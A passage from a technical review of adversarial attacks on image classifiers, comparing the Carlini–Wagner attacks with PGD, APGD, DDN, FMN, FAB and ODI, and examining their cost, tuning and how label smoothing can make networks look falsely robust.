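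Carlini and Wagner tried plain gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum, and Adam. All three found equally good solutions, but Adam was much faster. It came within 95% of the optimum in 1,000 steps 92% of the time, though they used 10,000 steps per round "for completeness".

These figures suggest that 1,000 steps are usually enough, but that depends on the learning rate. Perceptron Robustness Benchmark, for example, uses five rounds of 1,000 steps by default and a learning rate of 0.005, half the value in Carlini's code. If a black pixel starts at the same point on the tanh curve as in that code, it needs about 1,300 full steps to brighten by 0.1, more than one round allows.

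### PGD's step size and how Auto-PGD sets it

PGD needs a step size, a number of steps, and a number of restarts, meaning repeated runs from different random points. The attack succeeds if any run succeeds, so extra restarts can only strengthen it, but each one adds the computation of a full run.

The step size and the number of steps have to fit the budget. With a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, a pixel value can cross its whole allowed range, from 8/255 below the original to 8/255 above, in eight steps. With steps of 0.25/255, it can move only 5/255 in 20 steps, so PGD started at the original image can't reach the edge of that range. If the steps are too large and the loss is highest inside the range, a pixel value can keep jumping over that point without settling.

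*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) reviews attacks meant to fool networks other than the one they were built on. It describes AdaMSI-FGM, which addresses this failure to converge by replacing the sign operation with adaptive step sizes.

Croce and Hein point out that PGD with a fixed step size doesn't adapt to the number of steps remaining or to whether the loss is still rising. In their tests, the loss levelled off after a few steps unless the step size was extremely small, and such small step sizes didn't give better results. The number of steps is therefore a poor guide to an attack's strength.

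Auto-PGD, or APGD, adjusts the step size as it runs, so the user chooses only the number of steps. It starts with a step of $2\epsilon$, large enough to move a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other, and checks its progress at set points. In a run of 100 steps, these come after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 steps. At each check, APGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

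- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss.
- The step size didn't change at the last check, and the highest loss found so far hasn't improved since then.

The attack therefore keeps its initial step size at the first check only if it has raised the loss in at least 17 of the first 22 steps. Whenever it halves the step size, it also returns to the image with the highest loss so far. With a budget of 8/255, the step size starts at 16/255 and falls to 1/255 after 70 steps if every check halves it. A 1,000-step run has its first check after 220 steps, so it explores with large steps for longer than a 100-step run. APGD also adds momentum by combining three quarters of each new step with a quarter of the previous one.

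This rule works with any loss. With the margin loss, APGD gave lower robust accuracy than the best of six PGD versions on 37 of 43 networks. Croce and Hein also tested two other losses. Where APGD did worse with any of the three, the defence usually masked its gradients and a constant step of $2\epsilon$ worked best.

### The cost in gradient evaluations

Each step of PGD or the original attack requires one gradient, which means running the network once forward and once backward. Gradient evaluations are therefore a better measure of cost than running time, which also depends on the hardware and on how many images run in parallel. For one image, the costs are:

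| Attack | Gradient evaluations |
|---|---|
| PGD-20, one start | 20 |
| APGD with cross-entropy, as used in AutoAttack | 100 |
| APGD with targeted DLR, as used in AutoAttack | 900 (100 for each of nine target classes) |
| DDN, in its authors' tests | 100 to 1,000 |
| Original attack, code defaults | 90,000 |
| Original attack, 2016 comparison of losses | Up to 200,000 per target class |

One default run of the original attack uses as many gradients as running PGD-20 from 4,500 different starting points. The 2016 paper gets an untargeted result by attacking every wrong class separately. With ten classes, that would take nine runs, or 810,000 gradients at the default settings. The code also has a direct untargeted mode that needs only one run.

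Stopping early reduces the amount of computation. The code has an option to check the total loss every 1,000 steps and end the round if it has fallen by less than 0.01%. This loss is summed over all the images in a batch, so a few that are still improving can keep the whole batch running. Rony and colleagues used early stopping in their version and measured an average of 54,007 gradient computations on MNIST, 36,009 on CIFAR-10 and 21,309 on ImageNet. Attacking 1,000 ImageNet images still took more than 35 hours on one GPU, while DDN with 100 steps took less than ten minutes.

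Carlini and Wagner considered their attacks fast enough for a real attacker, since none took more than a few minutes per image. Adversarial training needs a much faster attack because it generates new adversarial examples throughout training. One pass over CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would take 4.5 billion gradients with the original attack's defaults, compared with 350,000 for seven-step PGD.

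Cutting the number of steps makes the original attack much weaker. Rony and colleagues also tested it with at most 100 steps per image, after tuning the learning rate and $c$ for each dataset. On ImageNet, the mean distance was 0.99 with 100 steps at one fixed $c$ and 1.58 with four rounds of 25 steps, compared with 0.47 for the full attack. All three versions succeeded on every image. A fixed $c$ was less reliable for harder targets. On MNIST, for the hardest target class, the attack with a fixed $c$ succeeded on 31.7% of images, compared with 69.9% for the four short rounds.

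Comparisons with equal budgets can therefore disadvantage the original attack. Pintor and colleagues gave their Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN) and its competitors about 1,000 queries each, counting each forward pass as a query. They set the original attack to nine rounds of up to 250 steps, so 1,000 queries cover only four full rounds. With a starting $c$ of 0.001, four rounds would only raise $c$ to 1, leaving no queries to narrow it down. Pintor and colleagues partly made up for this by trying several starting values and learning rates. Their results fairly measure what the attack can do with few queries, but not how small a perturbation it can find when given enough of them.

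### Small distances without a search over c

DDN doesn't need $c$ because it never adds the loss to the distance. Each iteration takes a step of set length along the cross-entropy gradient and rescales the total change to the image to a working distance. That distance grows by 5% if the last image failed to fool the network and shrinks by 5% if it succeeded. Cross-entropy works here because its gradient determines only the direction of the step, so very small or very large gradients can't upset the balance between loss and distance.

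In the linear example, DDN's working distance starts at 1 and grows to 1.05 in the first iteration. It then shrinks until it falls below 0.5 at iteration 16. After that, DDN alternates between success and failure, and each pair of changes multiplies the distance by $0.95 \times 1.05 = 0.9975$. By iteration 33, DDN has found an adversarial example at a distance of 0.5007. On a real network, DDN also has to find the right direction, which is harder.

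FMN works like DDN, but uses the margin loss and shortens the change only when it exceeds the current budget. DDN always rescales the change to the full working distance, which works poorly for distances that favour changing only a few pixels. FMN can therefore handle L0, L1 and L-infinity distance as well as L2. It sets its first budget by dividing the logit gap by the gradient norm, which gives exactly 0.5 in the linear example. After the first success, it adjusts the budget by a percentage that shrinks over the run from 5% or 30% to 0.01%.

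FMN is essentially PGD with the margin loss from the original Carlini–Wagner attack and a moving budget, and it solves the same minimum-distance problem as that attack. It follows the gradient rather than its sign, even for L-infinity distance. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, with L2 distance, FMN needed 94 queries to come within 10% of its own result after 1,000 queries, while the original attack needed 799.

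FAB needs neither $c$ nor a step size. It estimates the distance to each wrong class's boundary as FMN does, and moves toward the nearest one. To stay close to the original image, it averages two points on the estimated boundary, the one nearest the current image and the one nearest the original. It overshoots both slightly, usually by 5%, to make sure it crosses the boundary.

Whenever FAB finds an adversarial example, it moves the image 10% of the way back toward the original and continues. In the linear example, the first step reaches 0.525, the move back gives 0.4725, and the next step reaches about 0.503. A short final search along the line to the original image then finds the boundary at 0.5.

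*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* proves that multiplying all the logits by a positive constant doesn't change FAB's result, because the gap and the gradient grow by the same factor and their quotient stays the same.

FAB's iterations require more computation, however, because each needs a gradient for every wrong class. On one CIFAR-10 network, Pintor and colleagues measured 84 milliseconds per query for FAB and 25 for FMN.

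Attacks without $c$ still need some tuning. Pintor and colleagues compared choosing the best settings for each image with using one set of settings for the whole dataset. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, using one set raised the median L2 distance from 0.67 to 0.86 for the original attack, from 0.61 to 0.67 for FMN and from 0.64 to 0.66 for DDN. The original attack was the most sensitive of the three, even though it searched for $c$ separately on each image. FMN's results still depend on choices such as its step size, and *HO-FMN* (2024) tunes its hyperparameters automatically.

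Scionis and colleagues introduced APGD-min in July 2026 for L1, L2 and L-infinity distance. It combines FMN's moving budget with APGD's step rule. The attack estimates the first budget from the gradient, as FMN does, then shrinks the budget after each success and expands it after each failure. This replaces the repeated runs that a search over $\epsilon$ would need. The step size changes in proportion to the budget. At APGD's usual checkpoints, APGD-min can also halve the step size and return to the best adversarial example found so far.

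Scionis and colleagues also combined attacks into ensembles, using an algorithm that divides a fixed number of queries among them. For L2 distance, it selected the augmented Lagrangian attack from 2020, a primal-dual attack and APGD-min, and gave no queries to DDN or FMN. The first two use a weight similar to $c$, but update it during a single run instead of starting again for each value. The largest ensembles use 12,000 queries per image, counting forward and backward passes separately. By the same count, one default run of the original Carlini–Wagner attack takes 180,000.

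## The L-infinity attack

Researchers most often replace the L-infinity version of the original Carlini–Wagner attack with margin-loss PGD, since PGD is the usual attack for L-infinity distance. The replacement is a smaller change than it would be for L2, because each round of the original L-infinity attack resembles a fixed-budget attack. The original can't minimise L-infinity distance directly, so it lowers a limit on the pixel changes from round to round.

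### Why minimising the largest change fails

The obvious way to adapt the L2 attack is to swap the distance term:

$$\min_\delta\; c \cdot f(x+\delta) + \|\delta\|_\infty$$

Carlini and Wagner tried replacing squared L2 distance with L-infinity distance in the objective and got very poor results with gradient descent. Minimizing squared L2 distance pulls every changed pixel back toward its original value, in proportion to the size of the change. L-infinity distance depends only on the largest change, so its gradient is zero for every other pixel, including one whose change is almost as large.

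"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" gives an example with two pixels, one changed by 0.5 and the other by slightly less. The L-infinity distance term penalises only the larger change, so it does not discourage the smaller one from growing. After one step the second pixel's change may be the larger, in which case the term penalises only that pixel and the first is free to grow.

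To put numbers on this, suppose that the changes are 0.500 and 0.499, that the learning rate is 0.01, and that the weighted loss pushes both changes up with a strength of 0.3. The distance term pulls the larger change down with a strength of 1. At each step, the larger change therefore falls by 0.007 and the smaller one rises by 0.003:

| Step | First pixel's change | Second pixel's change |
|---|---|---|
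| 0 | 0.500 | 0.499 |
| 1 | 0.493 | 0.502 |
| 2 | 0.496 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.489 | 0.498 |
| 4 | 0.492 | 0.491 |

The L-infinity distance falls by an average of only 0.002 per step, and it falls even more slowly with more pixels. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image have changed by nearly the same amount, each step reduces only one of those changes, while the loss may be increasing the other 3,071.

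### A limit that falls round by round

Carlini and Wagner's remedy is to penalise every change that exceeds a limit τ:

$$\min_\delta\; c \cdot f(x+\delta) + \sum_i \big(|\delta_i| - \tau\big)^+$$

The penalty's gradient now has magnitude 1 for each change above τ, however many there are. In the two-pixel example with τ = 0.45, both changes shrink by 0.007 at every step and fall below τ after 8 steps, whereas the L-infinity penalty would take 26.

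The full attack works as follows:

1. Set τ to 1 and $c$ to a very small value, and start at the original image.
2. Take gradient steps to minimise the objective.
3. If the attack fails, double $c$ and try again, giving up when $c$ passes a fixed maximum.
4. If it succeeds with every change below τ, multiply τ by 0.9 and go back to step 2, starting from the image just found.
5. Otherwise, stop and return the image from the last successful round.

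The formula printed in 2016 has $\delta_i$ where the one above has $|\delta_i|$. Taken literally, it would penalise only brightening. With τ at 0.1, raising a pixel by 0.5 would add 0.4 to the penalty, but lowering it by 0.5 would add nothing. The omission is probably a mistake in the paper, since the three later implementations discussed below all include the absolute value, and one of them is adapted from Carlini's own code.

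The constant $c$ matters less here than in the L2 attack, where a low value can stop the image short of the boundary. The new penalty is zero for any image whose changes all stay within τ. If one of those images is adversarial, the objective's minimum is zero for every positive $c$. Each round is therefore a fixed-budget problem with $\epsilon = \tau$, and the full attack searches for the smallest budget at which it can succeed.

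In practice, $c$ still affects the path that gradient descent takes. A pixel's change can keep growing above τ if $c$ times the slope of the margin loss for that pixel is greater than 1. A larger $c$ lets the attack exceed τ temporarily, which may help it get past a poor local minimum, but the attack can also end with an image that fools the network and still exceeds τ. In the first round, $c$ has almost no effect because no pixel can change by more than 1, so the penalty is zero and the attack minimises only the margin loss.

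The final, failed round can take many gradient evaluations because $c$ keeps doubling until it reaches a maximum. Carlini's *l0 attack* code, for which the paper describes the same doubling procedure, sets this maximum at 2 million. Villalba's (2020) source code for *carlini_wagner_linf* uses the same maximum for the L-infinity attack, with a starting value of 0.001 and up to 10,000 steps for each $c$. The whole range contains 31 values and can require up to 310,000 gradient evaluations. The code avoids some of this work by keeping the last successful $c$ for the next round.

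### How many rounds it takes

Multiplying τ by 0.9 is a slow way to get from 1 to the budgets that people usually test. To reach 8/255, the number of reductions $n$ must satisfy

$$0.9^n \leq \frac{8}{255} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \geq \frac{\ln(255/8)}{\ln(1/0.9)} \approx 32.9$$

That means 33 reductions. Later code shortens the process by first lowering τ to the largest change in the image just found, if that is smaller, and then multiplying by 0.9. If the first round finds an adversarial example whose largest change is 0.06, τ drops to 0.054 and passes 8/255 after 7 reductions. Computation may fall by less than the number of rounds does, because when τ is still above the largest change, the objective is already zero at the starting image, and code that checks for this can end the round almost immediately.

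A linear example with two mid-grey pixels shows the whole procedure. Suppose that the gap between the true logit and the target's is

$$g = 0.8 - 3\delta_1 - \delta_2$$

The nearest adversarial example in L-infinity distance changes both pixels by 0.2. Plain gradient descent with the reset goes like this:

| Round | τ | Changes found | Largest change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.24 and 0.08 | 0.24 | Success |
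| 2 | 0.216 | 0.216 and 0.152 | 0.216 | Success |
| 3 | 0.1944 | None that work | – | Failure |

The first round follows the gradient, which is three times as large for the first pixel. In the second round, the penalty reduces the change to that pixel to 0.216, and the margin loss compensates by increasing the change to the other pixel. The third round fails because changing both pixels by 0.1944 closes only 0.7776 of the 0.8 gap. The attack therefore returns 0.216, which is 8% more than the optimal 0.2.

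The error comes from the size of the reductions. The attack never tries a limit between 0.9 times its best result and that result, so even with perfect optimisation in each round it can overestimate the distance by up to 11%. For a distance of 8/255, this error is less than one pixel level. Adam would do better in this example because the gradients are constant, so it would change both pixels equally and reach 0.2 in the first round.

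Each round starts from the last solution, known as a warm start, so little work remains after each reduction of τ. If τ falls from 0.10 to 0.09, the attack only has to shrink the changes between those two values, each by at most 0.01. According to Carlini and Wagner, this makes the L-infinity attack about as fast as their L2 attack run from a single starting point. However, later rounds tend to stay near the part of the boundary that the first round reached, even if another part is closer.

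Warm starts also require a strict test of success. By default, Villalba's code ends a round as soon as the margin loss is practically zero, without checking whether every change is below τ. The next round then starts from an image that already fools the network, so it can end after a single step without bringing the image any closer to the original.

### The 2016 results against iterative gradient sign

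Carlini and Wagner added a search over ε to iterative gradient sign, Kurakin and colleagues' forerunner of PGD, and compared it with their own L-infinity attack. The table gives mean L-infinity distances. Both attacks succeeded on every image except where the table shows a lower success rate.

| Dataset | Target class | Original L-infinity attack | Iterative gradient sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Easiest | 0.13 | 0.14 |
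| MNIST | Random | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| MNIST | Hardest | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10 | Easiest | 0.0092 | 0.0078 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 0.013 | 0.014 |
| CIFAR-10 | Hardest | 0.019 | 0.023 |
| ImageNet | Untargeted | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| ImageNet | Random | 0.006 | 0.01 (99%) |
| ImageNet | Least likely | 0.01 | 0.03 (98%) |

The advantage on the two smaller datasets was modest. On CIFAR-10, the difference for a random target was 0.001, about a quarter of one pixel level, and the older attack did better for the easiest target, so the paper's general claim that its attacks found closer adversarial examples on all three datasets is not quite right. Elsewhere, Carlini and Wagner describe the L-infinity results as comparable in quality to earlier work, whereas their L0 and L2 attacks reduced distances by a factor of 2 to 10.

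The advantage was larger on ImageNet, but the comparison wasn't entirely fair to iterative gradient sign. Carlini and Wagner fixed its step size at 1/256 (about 0.0039), which is about two thirds of a budget of 0.006, so the attack couldn't make fine adjustments. A smaller step might have narrowed the gap. In the untargeted case, both attacks had an average distortion of about one pixel level.

The ImageNet figures also don't support the paper's claim that the attack can give an image any desired label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel. Flipping that bit changes a value by one level, or 0.0039. The mean distortion for a random target was 0.006, so at least some images needed larger changes.

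The comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the falling limit. As the paper describes it, iterative gradient sign used cross-entropy, so the two attacks differed in both loss and algorithm. Carlini and Wagner didn't report results for iterative gradient sign with their margin loss, which is essentially margin-loss PGD without the random start.

Carlini and Wagner's L-infinity attack was about ten times slower than iterative gradient sign. They had made their L2 attack 10 to 100 times faster by running it on hundreds of images at once, but they hadn't done this for the L-infinity attack.

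Carlini and Wagner write that the L-infinity attack performed about as well on defensively distilled networks as on ordinary ones. That is true for MNIST, where the mean distance for a random target rose from 0.16 to 0.18, but on CIFAR-10 it rose from 0.013 to 0.023. The paper gives a distance of 0.002 for the easiest CIFAR-10 target, less than a quarter of the distance on the ordinary network. This is probably a misprint, since the distances for the other two kinds of target rose by more than three quarters.

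Other methods soon achieved smaller distances. *An ADMM Based Universal Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2018) uses the alternating direction method of multipliers, which splits an optimisation problem into simpler parts and solves them in turn. It reports a 100% success rate and smaller changes than the original Carlini–Wagner attack for each type of distance tested.

### Two adaptations in research code

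Some researchers kept the penalty but not the falling limit. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon and colleagues (2019) trained a CIFAR-10 network with 500,000 extra unlabelled images and used a Carlini–Wagner attack as one of their tests. Their repository contains an L-infinity version, *attack_cw.py*, that still searches for the nearest adversarial example.

In *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues trained networks on adversarial examples built against other networks. They assumed an attacker with a fixed L-infinity budget, and Tramèr's 2017 code repository for the paper adapts the Carlini–Wagner attack to that assumption. Its attack file, *carlini.py*, modifies Carlini's 2016 code.

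| Part | *attack_cw.py* | *carlini.py* |
|---|---|---|
| Limit τ | Starts at 1 and falls | Fixed at ε, 0.3 by default |
| Pixel range | Tanh substitution | Clipping inside the objective |
| Search over c | Five values, starting at 0.01 | Up to five values, from 0.001 to 10 |
| Steps | Up to 1,000 for each τ | Up to 1,000 for each c |
| Warm start | From one τ to the next | From one c to the next |
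| Result | Distance for each image | Error rate at ε |

Carmon and colleagues' code changes the order of the two searches. In the 2016 paper, the attack raises $c$ within a round and then lowers τ. For each value of $c$, *attack_cw.py* starts from the original image and lowers τ repeatedly. When one value of $c$ fails at some τ, the next starts at that τ, so the code doesn't repeat the easy rounds. The code stops lowering τ at 1/256.

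The code chooses $c$ much as the L2 search does, trying a smaller value after each success. In L2, a smaller value often gives a closer image, but there is no similar reason to expect an improvement with the L-infinity penalty.

A round in *attack_cw.py* counts as successful if any image it produces fools the network, even one with changes above τ. This is less of a problem than in Villalba's code, because the round continues after the first success and the penalty can keep reducing the changes. The code also keeps the adversarial example with the smallest actual L-infinity distance from the whole search.

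At a budget of 8/255, Carmon and colleagues report 64.9% accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack on 1,000 test images, and 62.5% under a PGD attack they tuned to their network. The paper cites the CleverHans library for its Carlini–Wagner attack, but *attack_cw.py* builds on the L2 attack from Foolbox, another library, so the published 64.9% may come from different code.

Tramèr's version solves a different problem. With τ fixed at the budget, the objective becomes

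$$\min_\delta\; c \cdot f(x+\delta) + \sum_i \big(|\delta_i| - \epsilon\big)^+$$

The attack stops at the first image that fools the network with pixel changes that are within ε or barely exceed it, since the image doesn't need to be any closer to the original. If 1,000 steps don't produce such an image, the code adds up the amounts by which pixel changes exceed ε. If the total is below 0.1ε, it multiplies $c$ by 10 and continues from the current image. Otherwise it stops because the changes are already too large. At the default ε of 0.3, a single pixel changed by 0.33 is enough to end the search.

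A penalty only discourages changes above ε, so some changes in the finished image may still exceed it. The evaluation script therefore clips every change to between −ε and ε before it measures the network's error rate. Clipping should rarely undo a success, because the code accepts an image only if the total excess is below 0.001. When the search fails, the script still checks whether the clipped image fools the network.

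The repository's instructions list this attack as "The Carlini and Wagner attack", with ε as one of its parameters. It keeps the margin loss, Adam and the search over $c$, but it no longer measures the distance to the nearest adversarial example. It is also close to margin-loss PGD. If a projection after each step replaced the penalty, no change could exceed ε and $c$ would be unnecessary. The main remaining difference would be that the attack uses Adam's steps instead of sign steps. In their ImageNet experiments, Tramèr and colleagues used PGD with Carlini and Wagner's loss to build adversarial examples, which they then tested on other networks.

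## The starting point, and the case of label-smoothed networks

PGD has to start within ε of the original image, because its first projection would bring any other starting point back inside that range. The original Carlini–Wagner attack only penalises distance, so it can start from any image. On most networks, the choice of starting point changes the result by a few points at most, but on networks trained with label smoothing, it can make the difference between apparent robustness and almost none. Fu and colleagues used a label-smoothed network to argue that margin-loss PGD and the original attack give completely different results.

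### Where each attack begins

Carlini's L2 code resets the image and Adam for each new $c$. All nine rounds therefore start at the original image and take nearly the same first step, so they aren't nine independent attempts.

The 2016 paper describes a more thorough procedure, which runs gradient descent from several random points to reduce the risk of getting stuck in a local minimum. Carlini and Wagner draw these points uniformly from a ball around the original image, whose radius is the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, nearly all of a ball's volume lies just below its surface, so 99% of the points are at more than 99.8% of the radius. In effect, each new run starts as far from the original as the closest adversarial example, but in a random direction.

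The public L2 code leaves this procedure out. *Diversity Can Be Transferred* (Tashiro, Song and Ermon, 2020) says that the original paper didn't use random restarts, but the paper does use them. Carlini and colleagues still recommend random starts. They write that starting away from the original image can reduce the distance found by 10%, and that at least ten starting points have worked well. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* describes a similar idea in FAB, but FAB draws its restarts from the surface of a ball whose radius is half the best distance.

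PGD usually starts at a uniformly random point within ε of the original image. For a CIFAR-10 image and a budget of 8/255, this changes each pixel value by 4/255 on average. The L2 length of the change is about 1.0, more than half the maximum of 1.74.

### Why random starts look alike to the network

A random start is far from the original image in pixels, but it barely changes the logits. Suppose that a logit gap depends equally strongly on all 3,072 pixel values, changing at a rate of $g$ with each one. An attack that moves every value by ε in the right direction changes the gap by $3072\,\epsilon g$. Random changes mostly cancel out. Each has a standard deviation of $\epsilon/\sqrt{3}$, so their combined effect has a standard deviation of

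$$\epsilon g\,\sqrt{3072/3} = 32\,\epsilon g$$

This is about 1% of what the attack can achieve.

Tashiro and colleagues tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network on ten uniform starts for each of 100 images. The mean distance between the resulting logit vectors was 0.38, and two steps of PGD increased it only to 0.43.

Their alternative, Output Diversified Initialization (ODI), chooses starting points that differ in their logits:

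1. Draw a random weight $u_i$ between −1 and 1 for each class.
2. From a random point within ε, take two sign steps of size ε that raise $\sum_i u_i Z(x)_i$, with a projection after each.
3. Run the main attack from there.
4. Repeat with new weights.

ODI raised the mean distance between logit vectors to 6.41. Its random weights can push any class's logit up or down, so half the time ODI begins by raising the true class's logit, which PGD with cross-entropy or the margin loss is meant to lower.

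Margin-loss PGD reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network to 46.06% with 20 uniform starts, and to 44.45% with 20 ODI starts and the same total number of steps. ODI also helped the original L2 attack, reducing the mean distance over ten restarts from 0.71 to 0.67 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.58 to 1.32 on ImageNet, though these runs were short, with at most 100 steps each. A single ODI start was sometimes worse than a uniform one, because a random direction in the logits may not help the attack.

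These results weaken the conjecture that Mądry and colleagues based on their 100,000 restarts. The starting points were all sampled uniformly, so the final losses may have clustered tightly partly because the network responds similarly to such points.

Uniform random restarts still help. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports that increasing PGD to 100 steps lowered an adversarially trained network's accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. An outside evaluation with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts lowered it to 52.9% on 1,000 of the test images. Random restarts weren't yet standard in evaluations then. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022), however, argues that choosing starting points at random is sub-optimal and slows evaluation.

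### One target class per restart

The loss can also vary between restarts. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato et al., 2019) introduced MultiTargeted, which picks a different wrong class $t$ at each restart and maximises $Z_t - Z_y$. The paper motivates this with a one-dimensional example in which the starting point determines whether margin-loss PGD succeeds.

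Here is a version with numbers. An image has one pixel, which the attack may change by any $\delta$ between −1 and 1. The gaps between the two wrong classes and the true class are

$$Z_1 - Z_y = -1 + 0.8\,\delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad Z_2 - Z_y = -1.5 - 1.7\,\delta$$

At the original image, class 1 is the runner-up, so margin-loss PGD started there increases $\delta$ to 1, where the gap is −0.2 and the attack fails. Class 2 would win at $\delta = -1$, where its gap is +0.2, but it becomes the runner-up only when $\delta$ is below −0.2, so PGD from a uniformly random start succeeds 40% of the time. MultiTargeted succeeds from any start when it targets class 2.

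Gowal and colleagues prove that this holds for any linear classifier. With at least one restart per wrong class, MultiTargeted always finds the best attack, because each gap is linear and so has no local maximum to get stuck in. In a million random three-class examples, ordinary PGD with two restarts found 96.16% of the possible attacks. The proof doesn't extend to deep networks, where either method can do better.

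### What label smoothing does to the logits

Label smoothing changes the labels that a network learns from. An ordinary label gives probability 1 to the true class and 0 to the others. Label smoothing takes a share α of that probability and divides it equally among all $K$ classes:

$$y_k^{\text{smooth}} = (1-\alpha)\,y_k + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

With ten classes and $\alpha = 0.9$, the true class gets 0.19 and every other class gets 0.09. Researchers introduced label smoothing to make networks less overconfident and improve their accuracy on new images. *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (Goibert, 2019) reported that it also improves robustness against several attacks, including Carlini–Wagner.

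With ordinary labels, cross-entropy keeps falling as the true class's logit pulls further ahead, so training always rewards a larger gap. With smoothed labels, the loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match the labels. This happens when the gap between the true class and each wrong class is

$$\ln\frac{1 - \alpha + \alpha/K}{\alpha/K}$$

For $\alpha = 0.9$, the gap is $\ln(0.19/0.09) \approx 0.75$. The logit ranges that Fu and colleagues observed fit this calculation well:

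| Smoothing factor α | Label of the true class | Best gap for training | Observed logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Unlimited | −5.00 to 15 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 4.51 | −0.55 to 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 2.40 | −0.30 to 2.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.75 | −0.08 to 0.7 |

The smaller scale doesn't by itself make PGD fail, since dividing every logit by 25 leaves the signs of the margin gradient unchanged. A more likely cause is that smoothing also pushes the logits of all the wrong classes toward the same value. Near the training images, these logits may hardly change with the pixels, so their gradients are a poor guide to which class is easiest to reach.

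### The smoothed network under eight attacks

Fu and colleagues trained a WideResNet-34-10, a large image classifier, on CIFAR-10 without adversarial examples. They tried a range of smoothing factors and chose 0.9 because it gave the highest accuracy under PGD-20. This suited a study of the effect, but tuning a defence this way would select the network on which PGD-20 worked worst.

They compared it with two adversarially trained networks, one trained with Mądry and colleagues' method and the other with TRADES, a variant with an adjustable trade-off between robustness and ordinary accuracy. All the attacks had an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The last three columns show accuracy in percent.

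| Attack | Loss | Start | Steps and step size | Smoothed | Mądry | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 94.74 | 86.83 | 84.92 |
| Fast gradient sign | Cross-entropy | Original image | 1 of 2ε | 67.17 | 56.88 | 64.87 |
| PGD-10 | Cross-entropy | Random | 10 of ε/5 | 64.01 | 52.32 | 56.12 |
| PGD-20 | Cross-entropy | Random | 20 of ε/10 | 74.83 | 51.24 | 55.09 |
| PGD-40 | Cross-entropy | Random | 40 of ε/20 | 73.15 | 51.14 | 55.89 |
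| Margin-loss PGD | Margin | Random | 20 of ε/10 | 74.10 | 50.73 | 53.69 |
| MultiTargeted | One wrong class at a time | Random, 18 restarts | 20 of ε/10 | 25.02 | 50.34 | 52.55 |
| APGD | Cross-entropy | Random, 1 restart | 100, automatic | 6.86 | 49.35 | 53.15 |
| ODI | Margin | Calculated, 20 restarts | 20 of ε/10 | 0.15 | 49.13 | 52.71 |

The smoothed network looked far more robust than the other two under the first five attacks but had almost no robustness under ODI. The same architecture trained with ordinary labels had 0% accuracy under PGD. Replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss changed the smoothed network's accuracy by less than one percentage point, so a paper reporting both PGD-20 and "CW-20" would have had two results that agreed but overstated the network's robust accuracy by about 74 points.

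Fu and colleagues call the APGD column "AA", for AutoAttack, but they ran only one of AutoAttack's four attacks.

### Why accuracy that rises with more steps is a warning

The smoothed network's accuracy rose from 64.01% under PGD-10 to 74.83% under PGD-20, with the same perturbation budget. PGD-20 therefore missed adversarial examples that PGD-10 found on at least 10.8% of the test images, and so overestimated the network's robustness on those images.

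Taking more steps can't cause this by itself. If PGD keeps the same start and step size and records every success along the way, extra steps can't reduce the number of adversarial examples it finds. But Fu and colleagues halved the step size each time they doubled the number of steps. Small steps follow the local gradient closely, and on this network the gradient often led to a poor local maximum that larger steps could jump past.

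The adversarially trained network's accuracy fell from 52.32% to 51.14% between 10 and 40 steps, as expected. The TRADES network's accuracy rose by 0.8 points between 20 and 40 steps, so a small increase isn't proof of gradient masking. An increase of more than ten points is much harder to explain without gradient masking.

Two other checks would have caught the problem. The one-step attack reduced accuracy to 67.17%, which was lower than PGD-20 managed. Transfer attacks, which don't use the smoothed network's gradients, also did far better than white-box PGD. Fu and colleagues built adversarial examples on an ordinary network and tested them on the smoothed one, which classified only 8.15% of the PGD examples correctly. The two adversarially trained networks classified more than 85% of them correctly. Carlini and colleagues advise checking that transfer attacks succeed less often than white-box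 attacks, because the opposite suggests gradient masking.

### The original attack from two starting points

Fu and colleagues then ran what they describe as the original Carlini–Wagner algorithm, once from a black image and once from the original image. The accuracies were:

| Starting point | Smoothed | Mądry | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | 8.49% | 42.12% | 51.29% |
| Original image | 37.83% | 43.14% | 52.73% |

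The starting point made a difference of 29 points on the smoothed network and less than 1.5 points on the other two.

The table doesn't show how the original attack compares with PGD, because the original attack's 8.49% and margin-loss PGD's 74.10% were measured under different budgets. The original attack had an L2 budget of 140/255, or about 0.55. A change that uses the whole L-infinity budget of 8/255 can have an L2 norm more than three times as large. The L2 budget permits a change of 0.55 to a single pixel value, which is 17.5 times the L-infinity budget, so neither budget contains the other. The study also has no L2 version of PGD. The table is still good evidence about starting points.

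The settings also differ from those of the 2016 attack. The study fixed $c$ at 0.1 instead of searching for it. It lists a "confidence bias" of −50, which presumably means $\kappa = 50$, since a $\kappa$ of −50 would have made the loss flat and the attack would never have left the original image. When $\kappa$ is 50 and the network's logits span less than 1, the margin loss never reaches its floor, so it still rewards a larger margin after the attack has succeeded.

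The fixed $c$ probably matters more, because small logits need a larger $c$. In the linear example, the smallest $c$ that works is $2d^2/m$, where $d$ is the distance to the boundary and $m$ is the logit gap. An attack with a fixed $c$ that starts at the original image can therefore reach the boundary only if

$$d \;\leq\; \sqrt{\frac{c\,m}{2}}$$

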